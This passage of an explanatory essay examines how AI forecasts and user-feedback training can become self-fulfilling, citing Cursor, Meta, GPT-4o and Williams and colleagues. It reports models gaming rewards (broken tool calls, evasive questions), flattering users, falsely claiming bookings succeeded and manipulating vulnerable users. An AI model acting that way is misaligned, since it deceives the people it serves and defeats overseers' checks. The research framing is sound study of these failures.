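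Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, that would supply this reason. The model predicts what an expert would say next, then generates its own words and continues from them. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have said at that point, and the training program scores the probability the model gave to that answer. The expert's answer never enters the conversation. The method needs an expert who can respond to what the model generates, because a stored transcript doesn't record how the expert would have continued after different words. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem.

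Outcome forecasts are easier to train in this respect. In the fifth check's reinforcement learning on resolved questions, a model scores worse if it treats its own reasoning as inside information, so we expect forecasters trained this way to make the menu mistake less often than a base model.

### When a search tool finds the model's own forecast

A model with a search tool can also be influenced by its earlier outputs after they have left the conversation. Suppose a newspaper prints the model's forecast of 5% on Monday. Some depositors withdraw their money, and on Tuesday somebody asks the model again. It searches the news, finds reports of the withdrawals and correctly estimates the new risk at 9%. The newspaper prints that, and by Wednesday the risk is 12.2%. These are the same figures as under repeated retraining, but here the model is frozen. If it reads the news accurately, its forecasts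 can climb to the fixed point of 25% in a few weeks of daily questions.

The search may also return an article that attributes a 5% risk estimate to analysts when the estimate came only from the model. If the model treats this as a second opinion, it makes the menu mistake indirectly. The mistake is harder to avoid here because the estimate appears in a search result, which the chat format marks as coming from outside.

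### Products that train on their users

Feedback that changes the weights can reward influence. For example, the code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next and displays the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

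Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

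When a programmer accepts a suggestion, the prediction comes true at least partly because the programmer read it. Say a programmer would type a certain line 10% of the time if left alone, but accepts it 40% of the time when the editor offers it. The expected reward for showing the line is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so training favours showing it. If the suggestion were scored against what the programmer would have typed unprompted, its expected reward would be −0.15. Tab therefore learns to predict what people will do after reading its prediction, which is the opposite of a counterfactual prediction. This is harmless in most cases, since people accept a good line of code to save themselves the typing.

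Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they release a new version as often as every five hours, after tests meant to catch any decline in performance. In live comparisons, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

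Cursor also describes two ways in which the reward went wrong. At first, it discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these never counted against it. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't penalise code that it hadn't written. The editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

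Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also harder to sustain, because people trying to get work done will complain. I find this convincing for code, where users can see whether it runs, but less convincing for advice about a bank, where the user may never learn whether the answer was sound.

Meta trained a chatbot on a signal that has more to do with mood than with usefulness. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. From a million examples they trained a reward model that predicts the chance of a heart, and then fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared the results in live use, with at least a million prompts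 for each version:

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. A model trained on this pattern said goodbye too early, in some cases on every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The gains are small in absolute terms, because a 28% increase on 0.1% is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% gain only just reached statistical significance. But the experiment does show that real users' reactions changed a model's behaviour, and that the changed behaviour drew more of those reactions.

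### Why a rating is not an independent label

Unlike the next token of a stored text, a rating doesn't exist until a user has read the answer. An answer can get a good rating by being right or by changing what the user believes or wants, and the training program treats both cases the same. In the first check's notation, the data distribution is again D_θ, and the influence term is no longer zero.

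As noted in the first check, policy gradient methods can reward influence without anyone computing that term. In the simple form that Jain describes, they can reward a suggestion only for its influence on the programmer's immediate reaction. The formula treats the situations in which the model makes suggestions as fixed, so a suggestion earns nothing for making the programmer's later code easier to predict.

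When developers store ratings and train on them later, the ratings are fixed during the run, but they depend on the earlier model that wrote the answers, like the model-influenced text in the third check. Han and colleagues' reward model is one example. But the new model usually starts from nearly the same weights and serves the same users, so whatever got good ratings last month will probably get them again. When the interval is two hours, the two models are almost the same.

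### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the earlier version the next day. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

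The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the causes. So the case is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

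User reactions also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' reactions. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. This is the selection among whole models described in the first check, here based on how much people liked the output. Even if thumbs ratings had not been used in training, the release decision would have favoured a model that pleased its readers.

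OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help against flattery, which people may tire of, but it does not make the labels independent and could make the original problem worse. A depositor who rates a forecast immediately rewards whatever she likes to read. In the first version of the bank, if she rates it for accuracy a week later, the forecast of failure gets a slightly better average rating than the forecast of survival, because the forecast of failure has had time to make the bank fail.

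### What ratings could teach a model

People noticed the harm from GPT-4o within days, partly because it was spread across all the model's users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines a case that would be harder to detect, in which a model behaves badly only towards the few users who reward it for doing so.

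They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, the users rated its replies, and a training method called KTO made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. The improved model then went into the next round. The conversations covered four kinds of use, with 128,000 different openings:

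- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed, but the users could not see that. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

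These habits appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had earlier received safety training against them. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

Williams and colleagues first had every simulated user give "gameable" feedback, meaning that harmful behaviour could earn a good rating. They then reduced the share of such users in the therapy chats to as little as 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else proper advice. It identified them from background information in the prompt, which suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the prompts didn't describe those users as gullible.

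The KL formula from the fifth check suggests why a small share of gameable users is enough. The formula gives the best distribution of answers separately for each prompt, so if the prompt shows what kind of user is asking, the number of other users doesn't affect that distribution. A smaller share means fewer examples to learn from, so learning takes longer but ends at the same distribution.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats. The safety data did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used the language model GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the model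 from making false claims about bookings. But the model then learned to steer people away from booking at all, which the filter missed more often. It did this with questions such as whether they were sure about the weather in New York.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the conversations about trying something harmful. The experiments show that this kind of training can lead a model to manipulate users when manipulation is rewarded, but not how many real users would give a thumbs-up to being manipulated. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. With up to ten turns, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so we still don't know how a better method would behave over long conversations.

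### Frozen models still act on the world

A model whose weights never change after release gets no reward for the effects of its forecasts. If a forecast makes a depositor panic, no gradient update makes similar forecasts more likely. The model's answers depend on what it learned to predict before release, so the second check is the relevant one. The depositor still panics just as much, whether or not anyone logs her reaction.

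People now have good reasons to listen to AI forecasts. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One developer built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months. Still, a forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast and delivers it in ten minutes.

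Some readers of AI forecasts can change what happens. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane thinks the forecasts probably already have a small effect on markets, since some customers use them when they trade. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that skilled human forecasters also consult AI systems before giving their own forecasts. A model's estimate can therefore reach people who never asked for it.

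A tournament win doesn't show which kind of predictor the winner is. The cup's questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, which a forecast on a tournament website is unlikely to change. The counterfactual forecast and the fixed point are the same number when the reaction strength is zero, and they differ only on questions like the bank's, where the reader can affect the outcome.

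A user could try to settle the matter by requesting both the risk if nobody reads the forecast and the risk if depositors do. These are conditional questions, about what follows if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers there expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

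Prediction markets add a slower feedback loop. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that he expects AI systems to dominate those markets soon. If he is right, systems much like the one in training will increasingly set the market price, which served as the stand-in predictor for the forecasters in the fifth check. For an event that reacts to the price, training on resolved questions would then teach the model a forecast closer to the fixed point than to the counterfactual forecast, even though no label depended on the model's own answers.

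The word "frozen" can also mislead, because a deployed system can change while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour within hours by editing its instructions, and found that stored memories about a user can sometimes worsen sycophancy. A company that runs several forecasting bots can also keep whichever has made the most money, which may favour bots whose trades move the prices they are betting on.

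### Questions to ask about a deployment

A reader who wants to judge a particular product can put four questions to its developer.

- *What do you log?* Ratings are the obvious case. Cursor also records whether an edit stays in the code, and Han and colleagues list further signals that a developer could use, such as whether the user comes back the next day. A signal that arrives later reflects more of what the answer did to the user.
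- *What do you train on, or select by?* A log that nobody uses rewards nothing. The answer should cover reward models, release decisions and edits to the standing instructions, as well as direct updates to the weights.
- *How soon does it reach the model?* Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters and release new models every few months. OpenAI's account qualifies this, since its April update used ratings from ordinary users. A long interval gives people time to notice a problem before training reinforces it. A short one lets training follow people's reactions closely.
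- *Who saw the output before it received its score?* If a forecast for the bank stayed in a log until the outcome was known, it counts as an erased forecast, and training on it is safe in the sense of the first check. If a depositor or a hedge fund read it first, the outcome may be partly the forecast's own work.

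## How to bring a language model closer to a counterfactual predictor

A developer whose model fails one of the six checks can change the corpus, the question, the training after release or the rule for scoring answers. None of these changes fixes all six kinds of failure, and each makes the model less knowledgeable or less useful, or takes extra effort.

### Training only on old text

The surest way to keep a corpus free of language models' influence is to include only text written before they existed. The developer picks a cutoff date, discards everything written later and trains a new model from scratch. If no later text is included by mistake, no language model can have written, edited or provoked any of the corpus, so the new model passes the third check. The cutoff also removes chatbot transcripts, which mattered in the fourth check.

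Economists and historians have built many such models for another purpose, which is to avoid hindsight. A model trained on text about the inflation of 2022 can't be used to test whether it would have predicted that inflation from the central bank statements of 2021. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several families. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Ranke-4B is a set of models with 4 billion weights and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens.

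Two larger models followed. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

Both teams measured how badly their models predict short descriptions of historical events, Levine and colleagues to study how a model anticipates the future, and Luo and colleagues to check that theirs respects its cutoff. In their models, the loss rises for events around and after the cutoff, whereas Luo and colleagues found that it stays roughly flat for a modern Llama model. Average loss can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked several models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Another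 language model judged whether each answer gave correct information that wasn't in the question, regardless of whether it got the year right.

| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
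| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

We can learn little from the first two rows, because a model that can't recall the events it trained on wouldn't recall leaked ones either. Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events. Levine and colleagues themselves found that Talkie knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

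Wrong dates are one source of leaks. A library catalogue may date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be misdated to the Victorian era. Luo and colleagues traced a model's answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this error. The introductions and footnotes that modern editors add to old books are another source of leaks.

A model can answer correctly about a later event without a leak. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Models that could not have known the answers still reached an AUC of up to 0.64. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so blind guessing gives 0.5. General expectations about dates and eras were enough to reach that score. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compare modern models with date-limited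 ones on the same questions, instead of with chance.

Fine-tuning can bring modern influence back. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers during preference training, and a smaller version of Talkie answered in listicles afterward. Luo and colleagues restricted their fine-tuning answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words, but Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples.

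The main drawback is lower capability. On an easy test of school science, Talkie's base model gets 55.8% right and TypewriterLM's gets 43.3%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either. Bad scanning is part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of compute, training on conventionally scanned text gives only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer AI-based scanners transcribe the pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts, which puts model-written text back into the corpus.

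The training data doesn't have to stop at 1930 to keep out text by language models. A 2018 cutoff would exclude nearly all of it and keep two decades of the web. But the model would be out of date, so a newspaper that wants a forecast for the invented bank would have to put the news since 2018 into the prompt. Language models' influence is strongest in recent news, so it would still affect the forecast through the prompt. Even a perfectly clean corpus doesn't settle what the model predicts when people will read its answer, as discussed in the second check.

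### Filtering text by its origin

A provenance filter keeps recent text if the developer has reason to think that people wrote it. The reason may be an archive date, a publisher's known practice or the output of an AI-text detector.

Filtering a corpus with the main detector from the third check would still leave many machine-written pages. The detector caught 72% of machine-written English texts and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written ones. If 25 of every 100 pages in a corpus are machine-written, the filter would remove 18 of them, along with about 3 of the 75 human pages. Machine-written pages would then make up about 9% of what remains. If the detector caught only 36%, as it did outside English, and had the same false-alarm rate, they would make up about 18%.

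Text that a model has only edited is harder to remove. The website classifier from the third check missed nearly all the sites whose pages a model had polished. No detector would catch text that a person wrote about events a model caused, such as a reporter's account of a bank run that a chatbot started.

Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained on a thoroughly filtered corpus might also learn that text by AI systems never reaches its "camera", the process whose output it predicts. It would then predict human writing even in a world full of AI. They see three obstacles. If any machine-written text gets through the filter, the rule "never predict AI text" no longer fits the data. Nobody knows how to control which rule a model learns about its own data collection. And a hostile AI could persuade people to write text of its choosing. The detector figures make the first obstacle look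 decisive for web text, because a filter that leaves 9% behind does not clean the corpus nearly enough.

Developers can also use dates as labels rather than as a cutoff. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text in date order, or attaching the true date and web address to every document. A prompt could then ask for next Friday's edition of a particular newspaper, and the model would be less likely to treat the date as fiction. Training in date order mostly teaches the model to predict over short gaps, and this ability may not carry over to longer ones. The labels must also be accurate, since a model trained on false dates can discount the date in a prompt. Neither method makes the forecast counterfactual, because next Friday's real edition will describe a bank whose depositors have read the forecast. Better labels may therefore move the model from writing fiction to predicting the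 fixed point of 25%.

### Asking only about the past

Users can ask about events that are already over. As in pretraining, the outcome is then fixed before the model predicts it, so the model's answer can't affect the outcome, whatever the model computes.

In one version of this, the developers ask the model about events that took place after the last text in the corpus was written but before the model was finished. If the corpus ends in December and they finish the model in June, they can ask whether the bank failed in March. A depositor could look up the answer by then, so such questions are more useful for testing a model than for advising anyone.

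The other version changes the past. A user might describe a 2024 in which regulators banned published forecasts, and ask what happened to the bank in 2025. Hubinger and colleagues call this approach very promising if the model generalises well, because it allows long and varied scenarios. But the model was trained on text about what really happened. They give the example of describing a nuclear war in 2020 to a model trained on text up to 2022. The model might continue the alternative history as intended, treat it as fiction, or treat it as a record that somebody has manipulated.

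Both versions require the model to correctly infer the current date. If it treats the date in the prompt as the current date, its predictions may account for readers who do not exist. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model might use its own existence as evidence, which would skew every story it writes towards a world in which someone builds it.

A more ordinary problem is that asking about the past removes the influence of this model's answer but not the influence of other forecasts. Suppose that in March depositors read a forecast of 5% from an earlier model, and that the risk after they read it was 9%. A model that answers accurately about March gives 9%, which includes the effect of the earlier forecast.

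### Prompting for a world in which nobody reads the answer

Telling the model that its forecast will go unread is easy and requires no training. However, the fact that a forecast goes unread can be evidence about the world.

Suppose a newspaper commissions a forecast for the bank and the prompt states that nobody ever read it. When the bank survives the week, editors drop such a forecast unread once in a thousand times. When the bank fails, it often fails before the paper goes to press, and they drop the forecast one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure given an unread forecast is

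(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 84%

The bank's risk with no published forecast is 5%, but a model that reasons perfectly would answer 84% because conditioning on the prompt selects the weeks in which something went wrong.

People rarely build a powerful predictor and then ignore it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that if a prompt describes a world where they did, the model may give high probability to a strange explanation, such as that a deceptive AI has already taken over. Its answer would then be a prediction of what that AI writes.

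Let c be the probability that the condition arises through ordinary events, and h the probability that a hostile AI exists and can fake whatever evidence the prompt contains. The hostile explanation then gets about h / (h + c) of the total probability. With invented values of 1 in 100,000 for h and 1 in 1,000 for c, that share is 1%. If c falls to 1 in a million, the share rises to 91%. Adding reassuring details to the prompt can therefore backfire, because every detail lowers c. Training on old text can help, because a model with an early cutoff should give h a lower value.

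A random draw makes the condition much less strange. Hubinger and colleagues propose that people commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator produces a certain result. The prompt then states that the generator produced that result, which corresponds to erasure in the counterfactual oracle. If the newspaper actually withholds one forecast in ten this way, c is 10%, and the draw gives no information about the bank.

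One weakness is that the prompt only reports the draw, so the model may assign some probability to somebody having tampered with the generator. A bigger problem is that other predictors' answers remain public even if this model's answers do not. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt would have to describe a world without any powerful AI, for instance after a disaster at the chip factories.

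A disaster that removed AI would also change the economy, so a forecast for a bank in that world would no longer apply to a bank in ours. Rubi and Johannes note more generally that predictions about a world without oracles may be of limited use in this one. They add that removing only the model is not enough, because people in that world would have strong reasons to build another.

Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about prompts in which people ignore the answer, and slightly more hopeful about prompts that remove other AI systems. Their analysis is theoretical. Testing the first kind of prompt would require outcomes for forecasts that nobody read.

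### Withholding live forecasts

Withholding some answers provides outcomes that those answers could not have influenced. A forecasting service answers live questions as usual, but after each answer a random draw decides whether to withhold it until the event resolves. The developers train only on the withheld answers. This is the erasure procedure that Armstrong and O'Rorke designed, and it restores independent labels for the questions people ask after release.

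The cost is a shortage of labels. Suppose the service answers 2,000 questions a month about events that each have a 5% chance. If it withholds 2% of its forecasts, it gets 40 labels a month, of which about two will be failures. The standard error of the measured failure rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 40) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. Withholding 10% gives 200 labels and a standard error of 1.5 points, but then one user in ten gets no answer. A service that stays at 2% can wait instead. After a year it has 480 labels and a standard error of 1 point.

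Even 40 labels would be enough to detect a model that had settled on the fixed point of 25%, since 25% is almost six standard errors from the true rate. Detecting smaller effects takes more labels. Because chance decides which forecasts depositors see, withholding is also a randomised experiment on the effect of publishing. When the forecast is 5%, 9% of banks fail if it is published and 5% fail if it is withheld. After one month, this four-point difference is about 2.4 times its standard error if 10% of forecasts are withheld, but only 1.1 times if 2% are, which could easily be chance.

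These calculations assume that the events are independent, but banks tend to fail together. Labels also arrive late, because a question about the next quarter takes a quarter to resolve. It therefore makes sense to train mostly on questions that have already resolved, as in the fifth check, and to use the withheld forecasts for correction and testing.

As the second check noted, people can defeat all this by asking again. An editor who gets no answer about the bank rewords the question and prints the forecast that comes back, so the developers train the locked forecast on an outcome that its twin helped to cause. If this happens for a share a of the withheld questions, repeated training settles where it did for the mixed records in the third check, with a in place of s:

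p = 0.05 / (1 − 0.8a)

If a is one half, the forecast ends up at 8.3%. If everybody asks again, it ends up at 25%, and withholding achieves nothing.

Rephrasing is only the most obvious case. Rubi and Johannes point out that answers to different questions can be logically connected, so a published forecast of the bank's share price may reveal the locked forecast of its failure. The service could respond by randomly selecting events instead of questions and locking every answer about a selected event, but this would make the estimate less precise. If the 2,000 questions concern only 400 events, withholding 10% of the events yields 40 independent outcomes, and the standard error is again 3.4 points.

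A service can't do this alone, either. A comment under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that separate oracles may learn from one another's public answers unless their owners use the same random draw. Competing companies would then have to withhold answers about the same bank in the same week. They also couldn't release a locked forecast because it looked urgent, since the forecasts still locked would no longer be a random sample.

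### Making predictors compete

Hudson proposes leaving the answers public but changing how they are scored. Predictors give forecasts conditional on what the reader does next, and each is rewarded only for doing better than a rival.

In his hospital example from the first check, patients have a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Suppose the hospital asks a predictor for both risks before deciding whether to give the care. It can score only the forecast for the option it chose, because it never learns what would have happened otherwise. An honest predictor's expected log score is −0.50 if the hospital gives care and −0.33 if it doesn't, because death is then nearly certain. The predictor therefore does best by claiming that care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds care and never tests the false forecast. An earlier theorem by Othman and Sandholm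 shows that no scoring rule for a single predictor can fix this in general, unless the rule accounts for which outcomes the reader wants.

Hudson uses at least two predictors. With two, the score of the first is

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q)

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the chosen option, and q is the true probability. With more than two, each predictor's score is its own s minus the average of the others'. If a choice makes the outcome easier to predict, both terms rise equally and neither predictor gains.

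Suppose the first predictor falsely forecasts a 95% risk with care and the second honestly forecasts 20%. Under Hudson's decision rule, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, so it gives care. The first predictor's expected log score is −2.41 and the second's is −0.50. Subtracting the other predictor's score from each leaves the first with −1.91 and the second with +1.91. If both misreported, either could gain by switching to the truth.

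His main theorem is that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the reader takes the option they truly prefer. Predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen option but only a weak one to be honest about the rest. He also proves that, under the same conditions, only zero-sum scores of this kind can work. Developers are therefore unlikely to arrive at the right incentive by accident.

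The theorem assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities and that the reader follows the decision rule. The first assumption is harder to meet. If one predictor has better information than its rival about the effects of care, it will outscore the rival on average when the hospital gives care, so it gains by making care look attractive. Hudson leaves differences in information to future theoretical work.

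He tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training gradient run through the reader's choice. Without a remedy, the networks became more accurate about whichever action the reader chose, but their accuracy over all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the reader's benefit levelled off early. Networks trained against a copy of themselves kept improving on both measures.

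Hudson then tried to train the manipulation out of networks that had already learned it. Removing the influence term, as training on historical data does, reduced the manipulation. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and further. Competition between identical predictions worked about as well as removing the influence term, as expected, because the two methods have nearly the same gradients.

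Ordinary pretraining doesn't need joint scoring, since its influence term is already zero, but the method matters for models that developers train on live outcomes. The newspaper could ask two such models for the bank's risk if it prints nothing and if it prints 5%, 10% or 25%. The forecast for printing nothing is the counterfactual prediction, but joint scoring creates a strict incentive to get it right only if the newspaper sometimes prints nothing. Hudson shows that choosing at random among acceptable options extends the incentive to all of them, so joint scoring also works best when the newspaper sometimes withholds the forecast.

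### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's proposal goes further by replacing the language model's training objective. His nonprofit, LawZero, calls the resulting system Scientist AI. According to LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, agency rests on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act). LawZero aims to build a highly intelligent system with as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible.

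The first section described the requirement that training never select a predictor for the effects of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues set out the rest of the design in their paper of June 2026, revised in July. It has three stages:

1. A program rewrites the corpus as statements that are either true or false. An article claiming that the bank is sound becomes a record that this author made the claim on that date. Only direct measurements, proofs and executed computations enter as plain facts.
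2. A predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement given others, including statements that never appear as facts in the data. It must give a probability to "the bank is sound" as one possible explanation of why the author wrote so. A second component proposes such explanations in ordinary language.
3. After training, separate code decides what to release. It asks the predictor how likely an answer is to cause specified harms, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high.

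The rewriting addresses the gap between predictor and character described in the second check. A language model that continues an investor's alarming letter produces more alarming text. The Scientist AI would instead treat the letter as something an investor wrote, and a user could ask about the bank itself.

Bengio and colleagues' predictor is not strictly a counterfactual predictor, because it may forecast the effects of its own answers. They treat a published answer as an intervention, in the same sense as Ortega and colleagues in the sixth check. For the bank, the predictor could give a 5% risk if nobody publishes anything, 9% if the newspaper prints 5%, and 25% if it prints 25%. When several forecasts would be accurate after publication, the code picks one by written rules that people can inspect, whereas nobody controls the choice among these fixed points in an ordinary model. If no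 forecast would be accurate, the code can pick the one that comes closest.

The dataset for the next training run may include effects that people observe later. This could restart the retraining loop from the first check, but the records would show which forecasts depositors had read. A predictor that used this information could learn the failure rate when depositors had read a forecast and when they hadn't.

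The case for calling the system non-agentic is that training is unlikely to produce an agentic predictor by accident. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply this argument to harms that need many coordinated false predictions. A predictor that helped a hostile plan would have to consistently understate the danger across many questions, and nothing in training would guide it to do so. As the first section noted, the resulting bound depends on two quantities that they argue, but don't prove, are small.

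The paper's argument also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and several such predictors acting on one another's answers, which is how two counterfactual oracles reached the fixed point in the second check. It does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to make a model's answers reflect what it has learned internally. The paper lists requirements for the rewriting stage but gives no finished algorithm. The whole proposal depends on that stage, and sorting the claims in trillions of words of ordinary text looks extremely hard.

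Critics have attacked both the use and the feasibility of the design. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) has theorems implying that the design cannot reliably block every harmful prompt when used as a guard for a more powerful AI. The paper also raises the question of why anyone would keep the untrusted system if the trusted one were equally capable. These are serious objections to using the design as a guard, but they don't apply to using it for forecasting.

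The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the method would be inadequate in practice and in theory, and that if it did succeed, it would lead to the same alignment failures as agents. It also expresses doubt that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design largely avoids this last problem, since the predictor may model its published answers. The practical objection will remain unresolved until somebody trains such a system on ordinary text and compares its forecasts with those of a language model of similar size.
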